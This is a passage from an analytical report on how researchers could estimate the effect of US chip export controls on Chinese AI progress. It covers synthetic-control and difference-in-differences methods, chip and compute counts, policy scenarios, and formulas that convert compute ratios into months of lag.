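Liu and colleagues used this method to check their results on the 2007 rule, for which they had data on thousands of firms. But with only one treated country, the researcher still has to use placebo tests to judge the uncertainty, so the shortage of donors remains a problem.

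### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

The closest real application concerns three chemicals that South Korea's chip industry bought from Japan. In July 2019 Japan replaced bulk licences for exporting them to South Korea with a separate licence for each contract. Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. The press mostly described the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

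Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, first used difference-in-differences to compare Japan's exports of the controlled chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of related products. Exports of hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon wafers, fell by 96.8% in the first quarter of the controls. An earlier version of the study (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) put the fall at 87.9%, which would leave about 12% of the trade, nearly four times the 3% implied by the later figure.

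Makioka and Zhang then built a synthetic control for South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan. The 20 donors were other South Korean import flows of related chemicals, such as silicon dioxide from France. Hydrogen fluoride from China and a group of inorganic oxygen compounds from Japan each made up 38% of the synthetic control. Some Japanese flows were too large for any average of the others to match, so Makioka and Zhang first scaled each flow by its value in the same month of 2017. The synthetic control followed real imports closely for the 18 months before July 2019, and then real imports dropped far below it.

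Makioka and Zhang report that this gap was among the most extreme in the placebo test. With 20 donors, ranking first gives a p-value of 0.048 and ranking second gives 0.095. For photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns, they had only eight donors, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.11.

The result of a placebo test can also depend on the data source. In a separate test that adjusted for earlier trends, the fall in hydrogen fluoride trade had a p-value of 0.028 in Japanese export records but 0.162 in South Korean import records. The estimated falls were about the same size, but South Korean import flows vary more, so large drops are less unusual among them.

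The heavy weight on Chinese hydrogen fluoride is a possible weakness. If South Korean buyers replaced Japanese supplies with Chinese ones, the synthetic control would rise and exaggerate the loss. The difference-in-differences results show no significant rise in supplies from China, so this error is probably small.

#### What the Japanese controls did to South Korea

South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because supplies from the United States and Taiwan rose. Imports of Japanese photoresist did not fall. The new rules covered only photoresist for EUV machines, less than 1% of the customs category by weight. Photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, which suggests a switch to the expensive EUV type. According to press reports, Samsung was buying EUV photoresist from a Belgian joint venture part-owned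 by the Japanese company JSR.

South Korea also responded with industrial policy. In August 2019 its government put the three chemicals on a list of 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years on making those products at home. By January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain had developed a process for mass-producing high-purity hydrogen fluoride, and by September Samsung was using some domestic supplies.

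Combined sales at four South Korean chemical makers were on average 39% higher in 2019–21 than in 2016–18. This growth is weaker evidence than the fall in trade, because sales were already rising before the dispute and Makioka and Zhang had no comparison group for the sales data. They call the sales evidence only suggestive.

The study shows convincingly that licensing nearly stopped one country's exports of one chemical to South Korea, but not whether licensing made South Korean chips better or worse. South Korean chip exports fell in late 2019, but the world market for memory chips was weak at the time. South Korea could also buy from suppliers in friendly countries, which US controls are meant to stop China from doing.

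### Why the method struggles with Chinese AI

No synthetic-control study of Chinese AI capability seems to have been published. The obvious design would count China as treated from October 2022 and build a synthetic China from other countries' AI scores, but almost every step would have problems.

Only the United States is ahead of China in AI. If China's best model scored 150 on some index and the best from France, Canada and South Korea scored 140, 135 and 130, no weighted average of the three could exceed 140. Synthetic difference-in-differences could remove the difference in level, but it would still require assuming that, without the controls, China's scores would have moved in parallel with those of countries with one or two serious labs.

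Adding the United States to the donor pool would improve the match but break the rule that donors must be untreated. Suppose the United States got a weight of 60% and the controls raised its score by 2 points because chips meant for China went to American labs. Synthetic China's score would then be 1.2 points too high, and the study would overstate the harm to China by the same amount. If lost sales to China had instead slowed American research, the study would understate the harm. Smaller countries are also partly treated, because their developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

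There is also very little data from before the controls to match. Epoch AI's estimates of the Chinese lag start in 2023, after the October 2022 controls. AI Frontiers dates the current phase of controls to 2018, so an untreated period would have to end before then, when nobody had yet built a model like those now being compared.

Computing power has a longer record than model scores, but the measurements changed in the same year as the export controls. China left the Top500 list in 2022, so a synthetic control based on that list would show a collapse in Chinese supercomputing that year. The database in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers so little of China's computing power that a fall in coverage from 20% to 10% would look as if China had lost half its computing power.

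The AI boom could also bias the estimate. Synthetic control can account for a worldwide shock if earlier data contain similar ones, because the fitting process then gives more weight to donors that react as the treated country does. But no shock before ChatGPT resembled the boom that followed it. If the boom raised China's score by 10 points and the synthetic China's by 4, the estimated effect of the controls would be a gain of 6 points even if they had done nothing.

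*The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes* (2023) estimates that the 2019 protests cut Hong Kong's real GDP per person by 11.27% in the first quarter of 2020. Covid-19 reached Hong Kong in that quarter, so the estimate can isolate the protests' effect only if the pandemic would have hit Hong Kong and its synthetic control equally hard.

The study's main contribution is a version of synthetic control for outcomes that don't rise in a straight line with their causes, as AI benchmark scores often don't. On the invented benchmark used earlier to explain Epoch AI's capability index, models with capabilities of 145 and 165 would score 27% and 95%, an average of 61%, but a model at 155 would score 73%. Weights that fit benchmark percentages can therefore fail to fit the underlying capabilities, so a study of AI should use a scale like Epoch AI's index.

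### The best design available for Chinese AI

Comparing AI tasks would work better than comparing countries. Chip controls should slow progress most on tasks where the best results require enormous clusters, and only a little on tasks where a good team can lead with a few hundred older chips. There are enough of these less demanding tasks to form a proper donor pool.

| Part of the study | Choice | Reason |
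|---|---|---|
| Treated group | Tasks that need very large clusters, such as general language models and video generation | Chip shortages should matter most here |
| Donor pool | At least 19 tasks that need much less compute, such as reading medical scans or recognising speech | The p-value can reach 0.05 |
| Outcome | Months by which China leads or trails the best result from countries other than the United States | A worldwide boom in one task partly cancels out |
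| Period | Every quarter from 2016 to 2026 | Includes some years before the 2018–19 measures |
| Starting dates | May 2019 and October 2022, tested separately | Neither marks the start of all the controls |
| Method | Synthetic difference-in-differences, with tasks and rules published in advance | Researchers can't choose donors to suit the answer |

The researchers would also have to assign multinational labs to countries. Google DeepMind's London staff, for example, use an American company's chips, so they belong with the United States.

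Like the comparisons between firms, this design would estimate only a difference, in this case between compute-heavy tasks and other tasks, so it would understate the harm if a chip shortage slowed progress on both. If Chinese researchers responded by moving from language models to speech recognition, performance on the donor tasks would improve, and the design would overstate the harm.

Random variation would also limit the study. Epoch AI's measure of the Chinese lag varied by ten months between 2023 and 2025, which is more than the controls can have set China back unless it would otherwise have taken the lead. Averaging across several treated tasks would reduce the noise, but only if the same few labs did not cause the fluctuations in all of them. The study could probably rule out a two-year setback, but it would be much less likely to distinguish a two-month slowdown from a two-month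 gain.

### Results from Made in China 2025

Comparing industries within China avoids having to find a similar country. Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, is useful for this comparison because it prioritized ten sectors at the same time, and an accompanying roadmap set more than 250 specific targets for them. American controls later restricted some of these sectors heavily and others only slightly.

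*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), written for a commission that advises the US Congress, assessed the results of the industrial plan of the same name. China met most of its main targets in electric vehicles, electrical equipment (which includes solar power), ships, space equipment, and medicines and medical devices. Results were mixed in aviation, new materials and chips.

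*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, also found that China was very strong in electric vehicles and clean technology but still depended heavily on foreign companies for advanced chips, commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and drugs. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, in a report summarised by the University of Jena, saw China as dominant in ships, rail and new energy vehicles.

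| Industry | US controls | Chinese results |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Few | Most targets met |
| Solar cells | None on the equipment to make them | Dominant in both cells and equipment |
| Drugs | Few | Still dependent on foreign firms |
| Older types of chip | Light | World capacity share up from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, below target |
| Advanced chips | Heavy | At least two years behind the frontier, according to many analysts |
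| Aircraft and engines | Partial, strictest for military use | Mixed, and still dependent on foreign firms |
| Space equipment | Heavy for decades | Most targets met |

China's progress in electric cars and solar power is evidence against the view that it innovates mainly when foreigners cut it off. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China's greatest progress came in industries without controls, often with foreign help. Tesla's Shanghai factory, for example, now gets over 95% of its parts locally, and its Chinese suppliers also sell to its competitors. Most of its early Chinese employees have reportedly moved to rival firms.

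Drugs and space equipment don't fit a simple rule that uncontrolled industries succeed and controlled ones fail. The result for drugs also depends on how success is measured. Blaugher and colleagues counted drugs as a success because they compared China with its own targets, whereas Boullenois and colleagues looked at how much China still relied on foreign firms.

### Market share in chipmaking equipment

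Chipmaking equipment should allow a finer comparison, because the controls affect the industry's many kinds of machine differently, but even the overall figures conflict.

| Period | Chinese firms' share of China's equipment market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6% | CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* |
| About 2023 | 15% | Bernstein, an investment research firm, cited by CSIS |
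| Third quarter of 2024 | 16% | Blaugher and colleagues |
| 2024 | 25% | CSIS's study of China's localisation drive |
| 2025 | 35% | CSIS's study of China's localisation drive |

The estimates for 2024 differ by nine percentage points, almost as much as the reported gain over the following year. Switching sources between the start and end dates would therefore inflate the rise in the Chinese share, which would appear to more than triple in two years, from 9.6% to 35%.

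Figures by type of machine are scarcer. CSIS puts the Chinese share in 2025 at 40% for both etching, which removes material from a wafer, and thin-film deposition, which adds it. The Chinese company Naura reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's production lines for an older type of chip. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, is much further behind. A team of former ASML engineers has reportedly built an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines, but it is a prototype and still far from a reliable product.

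Since October 2022 the controls have covered advanced tools for both etching and lithography, so they can't on their own explain why China does so much better at etching than at lithography. Lithography is harder, but China has also been denied EUV machines for longer, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the difficulty of a technology from the effect of denying it.

Company accounts offer a longer record. CSIS found that R&D spending at the eight largest publicly traded Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021. The fast growth before the controls is evidence against the idea that they started the boom. The later slowdown doesn't show that the controls slowed the boom, because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign machines in those years and may therefore have bought fewer local ones.

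### The triple difference

A comparison between industries can mislead if one of them was advancing faster everywhere. Batteries, for example, might have improved more than jet engines in every country. The triple difference corrects for this by making the same comparison in another country and subtracting it:

Effect = (change in China's controlled industry − change in China's open industry) − (change in the other country's controlled industry − change in its open industry)

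In the other country, "controlled" means the same industry that faces controls in China. With invented scores, the calculation might go like this.

| | Controlled industry | Open industry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +8 | +20 | −12 |
| Other country | +5 | +9 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −8 |

Comparing only the Chinese industries would put the harm at 12 points, but 4 of those points reflect a difference that also appeared abroad. The remaining 8 points measure the effect of the controls only if, without them, the difference between the two industries would have changed by the same amount in both countries. That assumption is difficult to defend for chips because China was subsidising its chip industry heavily.

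Jin and colleagues used a triple difference to study how often developers copied public code around four US policy events. They compared China with the United States, language-model code with other code, and the five weeks before each event with the five weeks after. The short window helps with the October 2022 rule because it ends before ChatGPT's release. But it also means the design can detect only quick reactions, not slower ones such as building a domestic chip industry.

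Jin and colleagues also identified countries only roughly. They assigned each copy to China or the United States by the hour it was made, counting 18 hours of the day as Chinese and six as American. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the European working day and the morning in New York. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American manufacturing. Another, the December 2024 rule, came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released its V3 model. That release would probably have drawn Chinese developers to language-model code even without the rule.

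### Whether the controls fell on weak industries

Governments deny technology that a rival can't easily make, so China might have struggled in the controlled industries anyway. The record on chips supports this objection. China aimed to supply half of the chips it used by 2020 but supplied 16.6%. That was two years before the October 2022 controls, although the measures against Huawei had already begun.

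Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or lacked an established global leader. Electric cars had no entrenched leader like ASML in lithography. CSIS similarly concludes that the complexity of a technology and its market predicts Chinese progress better than the strictness of the controls does. It compares solar-cell equipment with chipmaking equipment, which is similar in many ways but far more complex.

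A fair test would compare industries that started equally far behind and were equally hard to master. The choice of scale could also determine the result. If a controlled industry's market share rose from 5% to 15% while an uncontrolled one's rose from 40% to 60%, the controlled industry gained fewer percentage points but grew faster in proportion. Researchers would need several years of data from before the controls to see whether the two had been moving in parallel on either scale.

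The Entity List creates a bias in the other direction, because it often includes China's strongest firms. Cao and colleagues counted a technology field as sanctioned only if a listed firm was among the top 10% of Chinese innovators in the field or listed firms held more than 10% of its patents. At least some Chinese firms were therefore doing well in the sanctioned fields. Listing did less harm in sectors where China was close to the American level, so an estimate from lithography, where China is weak, would probably overstate the effect of similar controls on an industry where China is strong.

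### Money and engineers that move between industries

Controls can affect uncontrolled industries, just as they can affect unlisted firms. If a government reacts to denial by moving engineers from solar power to chip tools, comparing the two industries will exaggerate the gain in chip tools.

The solar and chip industries are connected. Naura makes equipment for both, and CSIS's industry sources put its battery and solar businesses at about 18% of its revenue. Skills and profits from solar equipment could therefore have helped it make better chip tools. In that case, an uncontrolled industry would have benefited a controlled one, which could have happened without any controls. There is little evidence on how many engineers have moved between such fields.

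Fear of controls can also change an industry before any rule applies to it. Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chipmaker, began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. The effort occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. If a study used the years from 2019 until the controls as its pre-denial baseline, part of the Chinese response would be counted as the normal trend.

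Older chips are a poor comparison for advanced ones because the same companies make both and can shift investment between them. CSIS thinks that Chinese firms turned to older chips partly because the controls kept them from competing at the frontier. If denial set advanced chips back by 5 points and the diverted investment raised older chips by 5, comparing the two would show a loss of 10.

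## Estimates built up from chips and computing power

Comparisons with other countries, firms or industries require something unaffected by the controls, and very little in Chinese AI is unaffected. Chip analysts avoid this problem by starting with the computing power that the controls take away. They count China's chips, convert the count into computing power, estimate how much China would have had without the controls, and translate the difference into months of AI progress.

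### Counting the chips

China makes AI chips, imports them legally, smuggles them and rents them in other countries.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon, but could finish only 200,000–300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of US rules, so some chips counted as Chinese contain Taiwanese silicon.

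Factory capacity suggests a much higher figure. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to Congress by Gregory Allen of CSIS, cites industry sources who expected SMIC to process 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre line by the end of 2025. That would be enough for millions of Huawei AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else on the line, but Huawei also needs it for phone and laptop chips. The weakest assumption is therefore the share of capacity that goes to AI.

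Legal imports are easier to count because Nvidia reports its sales. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800 and H800 chips before the 2023 ban and projects another 1.9 million weaker chips, mainly H20s, for 2024–25. The projection includes deliveries that later licensing rules could stop.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) studies smuggling by comparing Taiwan's and China's trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

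Much of that gap is legal trade, because the customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Units arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000, which they think only AI hardware could explain. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and they estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. The Colossus data centre in Memphis used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power.

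The price argument is reasonable, but the 1.5-gigawatt total is based partly on private data. Direct sightings involve far fewer chips. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that an Israeli security firm found 32 banned chips.

Rented chips are the hardest to count, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. CSIS leaves out both smuggled and rented chips. Adding a million smuggled chips would raise its Chinese total of 4.6 million by more than a fifth. The percentage increase in computing power would be larger, since smugglers have little reason to carry weak chips.

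### Converting chips into compute

The simplest conversion multiplies the number of chips by each chip's total processing performance. McGuire did this for Huawei and Nvidia, using a median and a high case for Huawei.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
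| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei goes from making 18% as many chips as Nvidia to making 40% as many, yet its share of compute falls by more than half, entirely because its chips fall further behind in quality. McGuire took the quality figures from the companies' published plans, in which Nvidia's best chip goes from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times by late 2027. Huawei's planned chips for 2026 were less powerful than its existing 910C. In 2026 Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, put the gap at five to eight times, still well below seventeen.

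A chip's rated computing power also differs from the useful work it does. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C did 60% as much work as Nvidia's H100, although its rated computing power is about 80% as high. Using the rating therefore overstates Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's by about a third.

A single figure for computing power also doesn't show which tasks a chip is good at. Nvidia's H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, so 1.9 million H20s are worth only about 300,000 H200s on this measure. The H20 compares much better at inference (running a finished model). *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, points out that labs now use inference to generate training data and in reinforcement learning. Processing power alone therefore understates how much H20s can contribute to new models.

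Published estimates of the overall American advantage differ mainly because they count different things. *America and China*, published in November 2026 by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, put the advantage at roughly seven to one.

| Estimate | What it counts | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 times |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known systems, early 2025 | 5 times |
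| Freedom Frequency | Compute capacity, late 2026 | 7 times |
| McGuire | Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2025, high case | 20 times |

McGuire's ratio is so high because it covers one year's output from two companies and leaves out everything China imports. It shows how badly China would fare with only Huawei's chips, but China has always had other chips too.

### Chinese compute without the controls

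The chip historian Chris Miller made the case in AI Frontiers for SMIC as the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, and he extends it to memory. He argues that with better machines, the Chinese company CXMT would have been closer to producing cutting-edge high-bandwidth memory. Huawei instead gets most of that memory from abroad, some of it through smugglers.

Allen goes a little further in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* and thinks Chinese chipmakers might now be "at or near parity with the global leaders" if they had EUV machines. SMIC reportedly ordered one in April 2018, and Allen's sources say it planned to develop its process with European research labs. Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, in 2019, a year before Nvidia began selling one. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

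Miller's and Allen's estimates are best read as counterfactuals for a world with no equipment controls at all, rather than one where only the EUV ban was missing. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) notes that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. The ban did not keep SMIC from making those chips, though it probably raised costs and blocked more advanced ones. Allen also reports that the bottleneck in expanding 7-nanometre production was American equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, not lithography. Even with EUV machines, SMIC might have made few extra chips without enough of those tools.

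Allen also considers what would have happened if the Biden administration had not blocked exports of finished chips. He thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. At the prices he gives, $25,000–60,000 each, the chips alone would cost $25–60 billion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. It attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as to the export controls.

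McGuire argues that Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If so, their present budgets are a poor guide to what they would have spent without sanctions. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies 60% more than it would without sanctions, and cites reports that they spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies do. Together, these figures imply that American companies buy about 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute. An estimate that takes present budgets as given would attribute only the factor of 1.6 to sanctions, but if McGuire is right, sanctions also explain much of the factor of 4.

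| Chinese spending without sanctions | US advantage without sanctions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 times |
| Twice as high | 2 times |
| As high as American spending | None |

The estimate also depends on chip supply. Allen notes that a shortage of TSMC capacity limited Nvidia's sales, so extra chips for China might have come out of American orders. Suppose that under the controls the United States has 7 million chips and China has 1 million, and that China would otherwise have bought another 1.5 million. If chipmakers could have increased production to supply them, the United States would have had 2.8 times as many chips as China (7 million to 2.5 million). If all of them had come out of American orders, it would have had 2.2 times as many (5.5 million to 2.5 million).

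Beijing's decisions can also make these estimates wrong. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington allowed sales, but in April the Commerce Secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from them, according to the newsletter AI Central. US conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas.

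The H200 stalemate suggests that Beijing was at least partly serious about protecting its own chipmakers when it earlier refused the H20, a move McGuire had interpreted as a negotiating tactic. Years of denial may have made China less willing to buy American chips, so lifting the controls today may not recreate the conditions that would exist if they had never been imposed.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

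In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared two future policies, using the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms.

In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

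In the enforcement scenario, the United States restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio rises to 17 if Chinese production grows weakly, but falls to 5 if it grows strongly.

| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

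Rhodium Group regards closing off smuggling and unregulated rental as essential in both scenarios. That may be why, even under the transactional policy, the 2027 ratio is slightly above 6, where strict enforcement starts. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely commit fully to neither policy while Beijing keeps pursuing self-reliance.

These ratios compare two future policies, both of which involve denial. They also use a different count for each country. The American figure includes all computing power installed in the United States, whoever uses it, while the Chinese figure includes all computing power Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. A chip in Texas that a Chinese firm rents could therefore be counted in both figures.

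The most relevant year depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group sees the central question as whether AI that builds its own successors will give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the advantage is decisive and comes soon, the 2027 column matters most.

### From compute to months

A ratio becomes a length of time if American compute grows at a steady rate. If the United States has *r* times as much compute as China and its compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it had China's present amount *T* years ago, where *g* to the power *T* equals *r*. Therefore

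Lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(annual growth factor)

With illustrative growth of 3 times a year, a ratio of 6 implies a lag of ln(6) / ln(3) = 1.63 years, or about 20 months. Doubling any ratio adds ln(2) / ln(3) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario doubles the ratio in 2027, so by this formula it would put China another 7.6 months behind that year.

The growth rate matters almost as much as the ratio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. McGuire gives a factor of 4.2 a year for the compute used in the largest training runs. Neither figure covers a country's total stock of computing power, which the formula requires.

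| US advantage | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 3 times | Growth of 4.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 14 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 5 times | 21 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 23 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| 7 times | 25 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| 12 times | 33 months | 27 months | 21 months |
| 17 times | 37 months | 31 months | 24 months |

Errors in counting chips lead to errors in the estimated lag. If compute triples each year, an analyst who overstates China's compute by a factor of two will estimate a lag that is 7.6 months too short. That error is nearly twice the four-month capability lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026. McGuire's median and high cases for Huawei differ by exactly a factor of two.

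### Why the capability lag is shorter

Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to eight months on general tests in 2026, which is shorter than every figure in that table. Freedom Frequency gives a model lead of six to nine months and a sevenfold compute advantage, which the formula would convert to 21 months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models.

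Much of the mismatch comes from an assumption hidden in the formula. It treats a Chinese lab as an American lab from 20 months ago, with that lab's algorithms as well as its compute. Chinese labs actually use much newer methods, which they learn from published papers and open models or discover for themselves. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can do by 3 each year. If Chinese labs learned every improvement immediately, they would lag only in compute, while the American frontier would advance on both:

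Lag in years = ln(ratio) / ln(compute growth × algorithm growth)

If both grow threefold each year, a ratio of 6 gives a lag of ln(6) / ln(9) = 0.82 years, or just under 10 months. Sharing all algorithms would halve the predicted lag. In practice, American labs keep many methods secret, though Allen says American companies had already found, but not disclosed, some of the improvements DeepSeek published.

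Chinese efficiency research could shorten the lag further. DeepSeek designed its V3 model around the slow data links of the H800, and Western researchers have confirmed that its techniques work. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Some of the efficiency gains may therefore only make up for worse hardware.

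National totals also include chips that serve customers or run unrelated programs rather than train new models. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training run of V3. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to the company would complete that run in under 12 days. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run.

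CSIS similarly thinks that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one lab to keep up. It judged that China could match the 100,000-chip clusters of the time, but expected patched-together supplies to fall short once a frontier model needed millions of chips. However, a single training run is a small part of a lab's costs. V3's run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, while SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek and its parent company's spending on servers at $1.6 billion.

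The next table combines these explanations, using invented values for efficiency and training share.

| Assumption added | Effective ratio | Yearly growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 6 | 3 times | 20 months |
| Chinese labs share all algorithms | 6 | 9 times | 10 months |
| They also get 1.5 times as much from each unit of compute | 4 | 9 times | 8 months |
| They also devote twice the share of compute to training | 2 | 9 times | 4 months |

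The last row matches Epoch AI's average of four months, but this is not evidence for these particular values, because many other combinations would give the same result. Distillation could shorten the lag in any row, and in some of those combinations it would be the main reason the lag is only four months.

Diminishing returns to scale, a popular explanation for the mismatch, can't explain it alone. Suppose that only compute mattered and that six times the compute made a model only slightly better. An American lab would have reached China's present level 20 months ago, when it had China's present compute. The gap in scores would be smaller, but the lag would still be 20 months. Diminishing returns shorten the lag only if something else that both countries share, such as algorithms or data, is also improving models.

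Smuggling and renting can explain part of the mismatch only if the compute ratio excludes them, as the CSIS count does. Rhodium Group's ratio is meant to include all the compute available to Chinese firms, so using smuggling and renting to explain the mismatch would count the same chips twice.

The puzzle gets worse if many of China's chips are idle. If 80% of China's AI chips were unused, as some media reports have suggested, and all American chips were in use, a sixfold American lead in chips owned would be a thirtyfold lead in chips used. The simple formula would then predict a lag of 37 months. Miller says the controls may have caused some of this waste by leading state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, though he calls the evidence weak.

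A formula that overstates China's lag will probably also overstate the harm done by denial. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the controls raised the American advantage from 4 times to 6.4 times if Chinese spending would have been the same without the controls. That is a setback of about five months by the simple formula, and less than three months if Chinese labs share all algorithms. If Chinese spending would have matched American spending, the corresponding setbacks are 20 and 10 months. Chip counts aren't enough to tell which estimate is closest, because that depends on what Chinese firms would have spent and how they learn.

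### What the models assume about induced innovation

None of these estimates of the setback include anything China gained from being denied chips. McGuire uses the same forecast for Huawei's output whether or not the United States exports H200s. IFP writes in its study of H200 exports that they "would likely do little to slow China's indigenization efforts". If sales of foreign chips would have taken customers and money from Huawei, both overstate how much the exports would add to China's computing power.

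Allen offers evidence for treating the Chinese effort as fixed. He compares selling China chipmaking equipment to selling it nuclear submarines, which it would surely buy and copy while continuing to build its own. He accepts that the controls made China's government and companies more eager to replace foreign equipment, but argues that wanting substitutes doesn't by itself produce them faster. This is a good reason to think Chinese efforts would have continued without the controls. It doesn't show how large they would have been, and an estimate of induced innovation requires that figure.

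Rhodium Group's scenarios are more useful here because they include both weak and strong Chinese production, although they treat the strength of production as an uncertainty and not as a result of US policy. If production is equally weak under either policy, strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17, an increase equivalent to about 13 months by the simple formula. If production is equally strong, enforcement raises the ratio from 3 to 5, or about 6 months.

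Critics of the controls expect enforcement to turn weak Chinese production into strong production. The comparison that fits their view is between a transactional policy with weak production and strict enforcement with strong production. Both give a ratio of 5, so induced innovation would cancel the whole benefit of enforcement by 2030 but would not yet put China ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Enforcement would backfire by that date only if it raised Chinese production above even Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

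## Changes in the controls as tests, 2019 to 2026

Estimates based on chip counts have to assume how computing power turns into progress. Changes in the controls offer a way to check that assumption. If the controls matter, Chinese AI progress should slow after Washington tightens them and speed up after it loosens them, and Washington has done both since 2019. But some of the changes barely altered which chips China could get, and others coincided with bigger events.

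### Event studies and interrupted time series

An event study arranges outcomes by how long before or after an event they occurred, and compares each period with the last one before the event:

Effect *k* weeks after the event = *Y*(*k* weeks after) − *Y*(the week before)

Averaging over several events partly cancels out chance movements around any one date. If there is an untreated group, the researcher also subtracts that group's change. Event studies work best on outcomes that react quickly, such as share prices. Crosignani and colleagues used one to find the 2.5% fall in American suppliers' share prices.

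An interrupted time series uses a longer record of a single outcome. The researcher fits a trend to the period before the rule, extends it past the rule, and measures how far the real outcome departs from it:

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × After + *d* × After × (*t* − *T*)

*T* is the date of the rule, and After is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old pace is *b*, any sudden jump is *c*, and any change of pace is *d*. Suppose a country's best model has been gaining 1 point a month and stands at 100 when a rule takes effect. If the pace then drops to 0.8 points a month with no sudden jump, the score after a year is 109.6 instead of 112. In this case *c* is 0, *d* is −0.2, and the rule's estimated effect after a year is −2.4 points.

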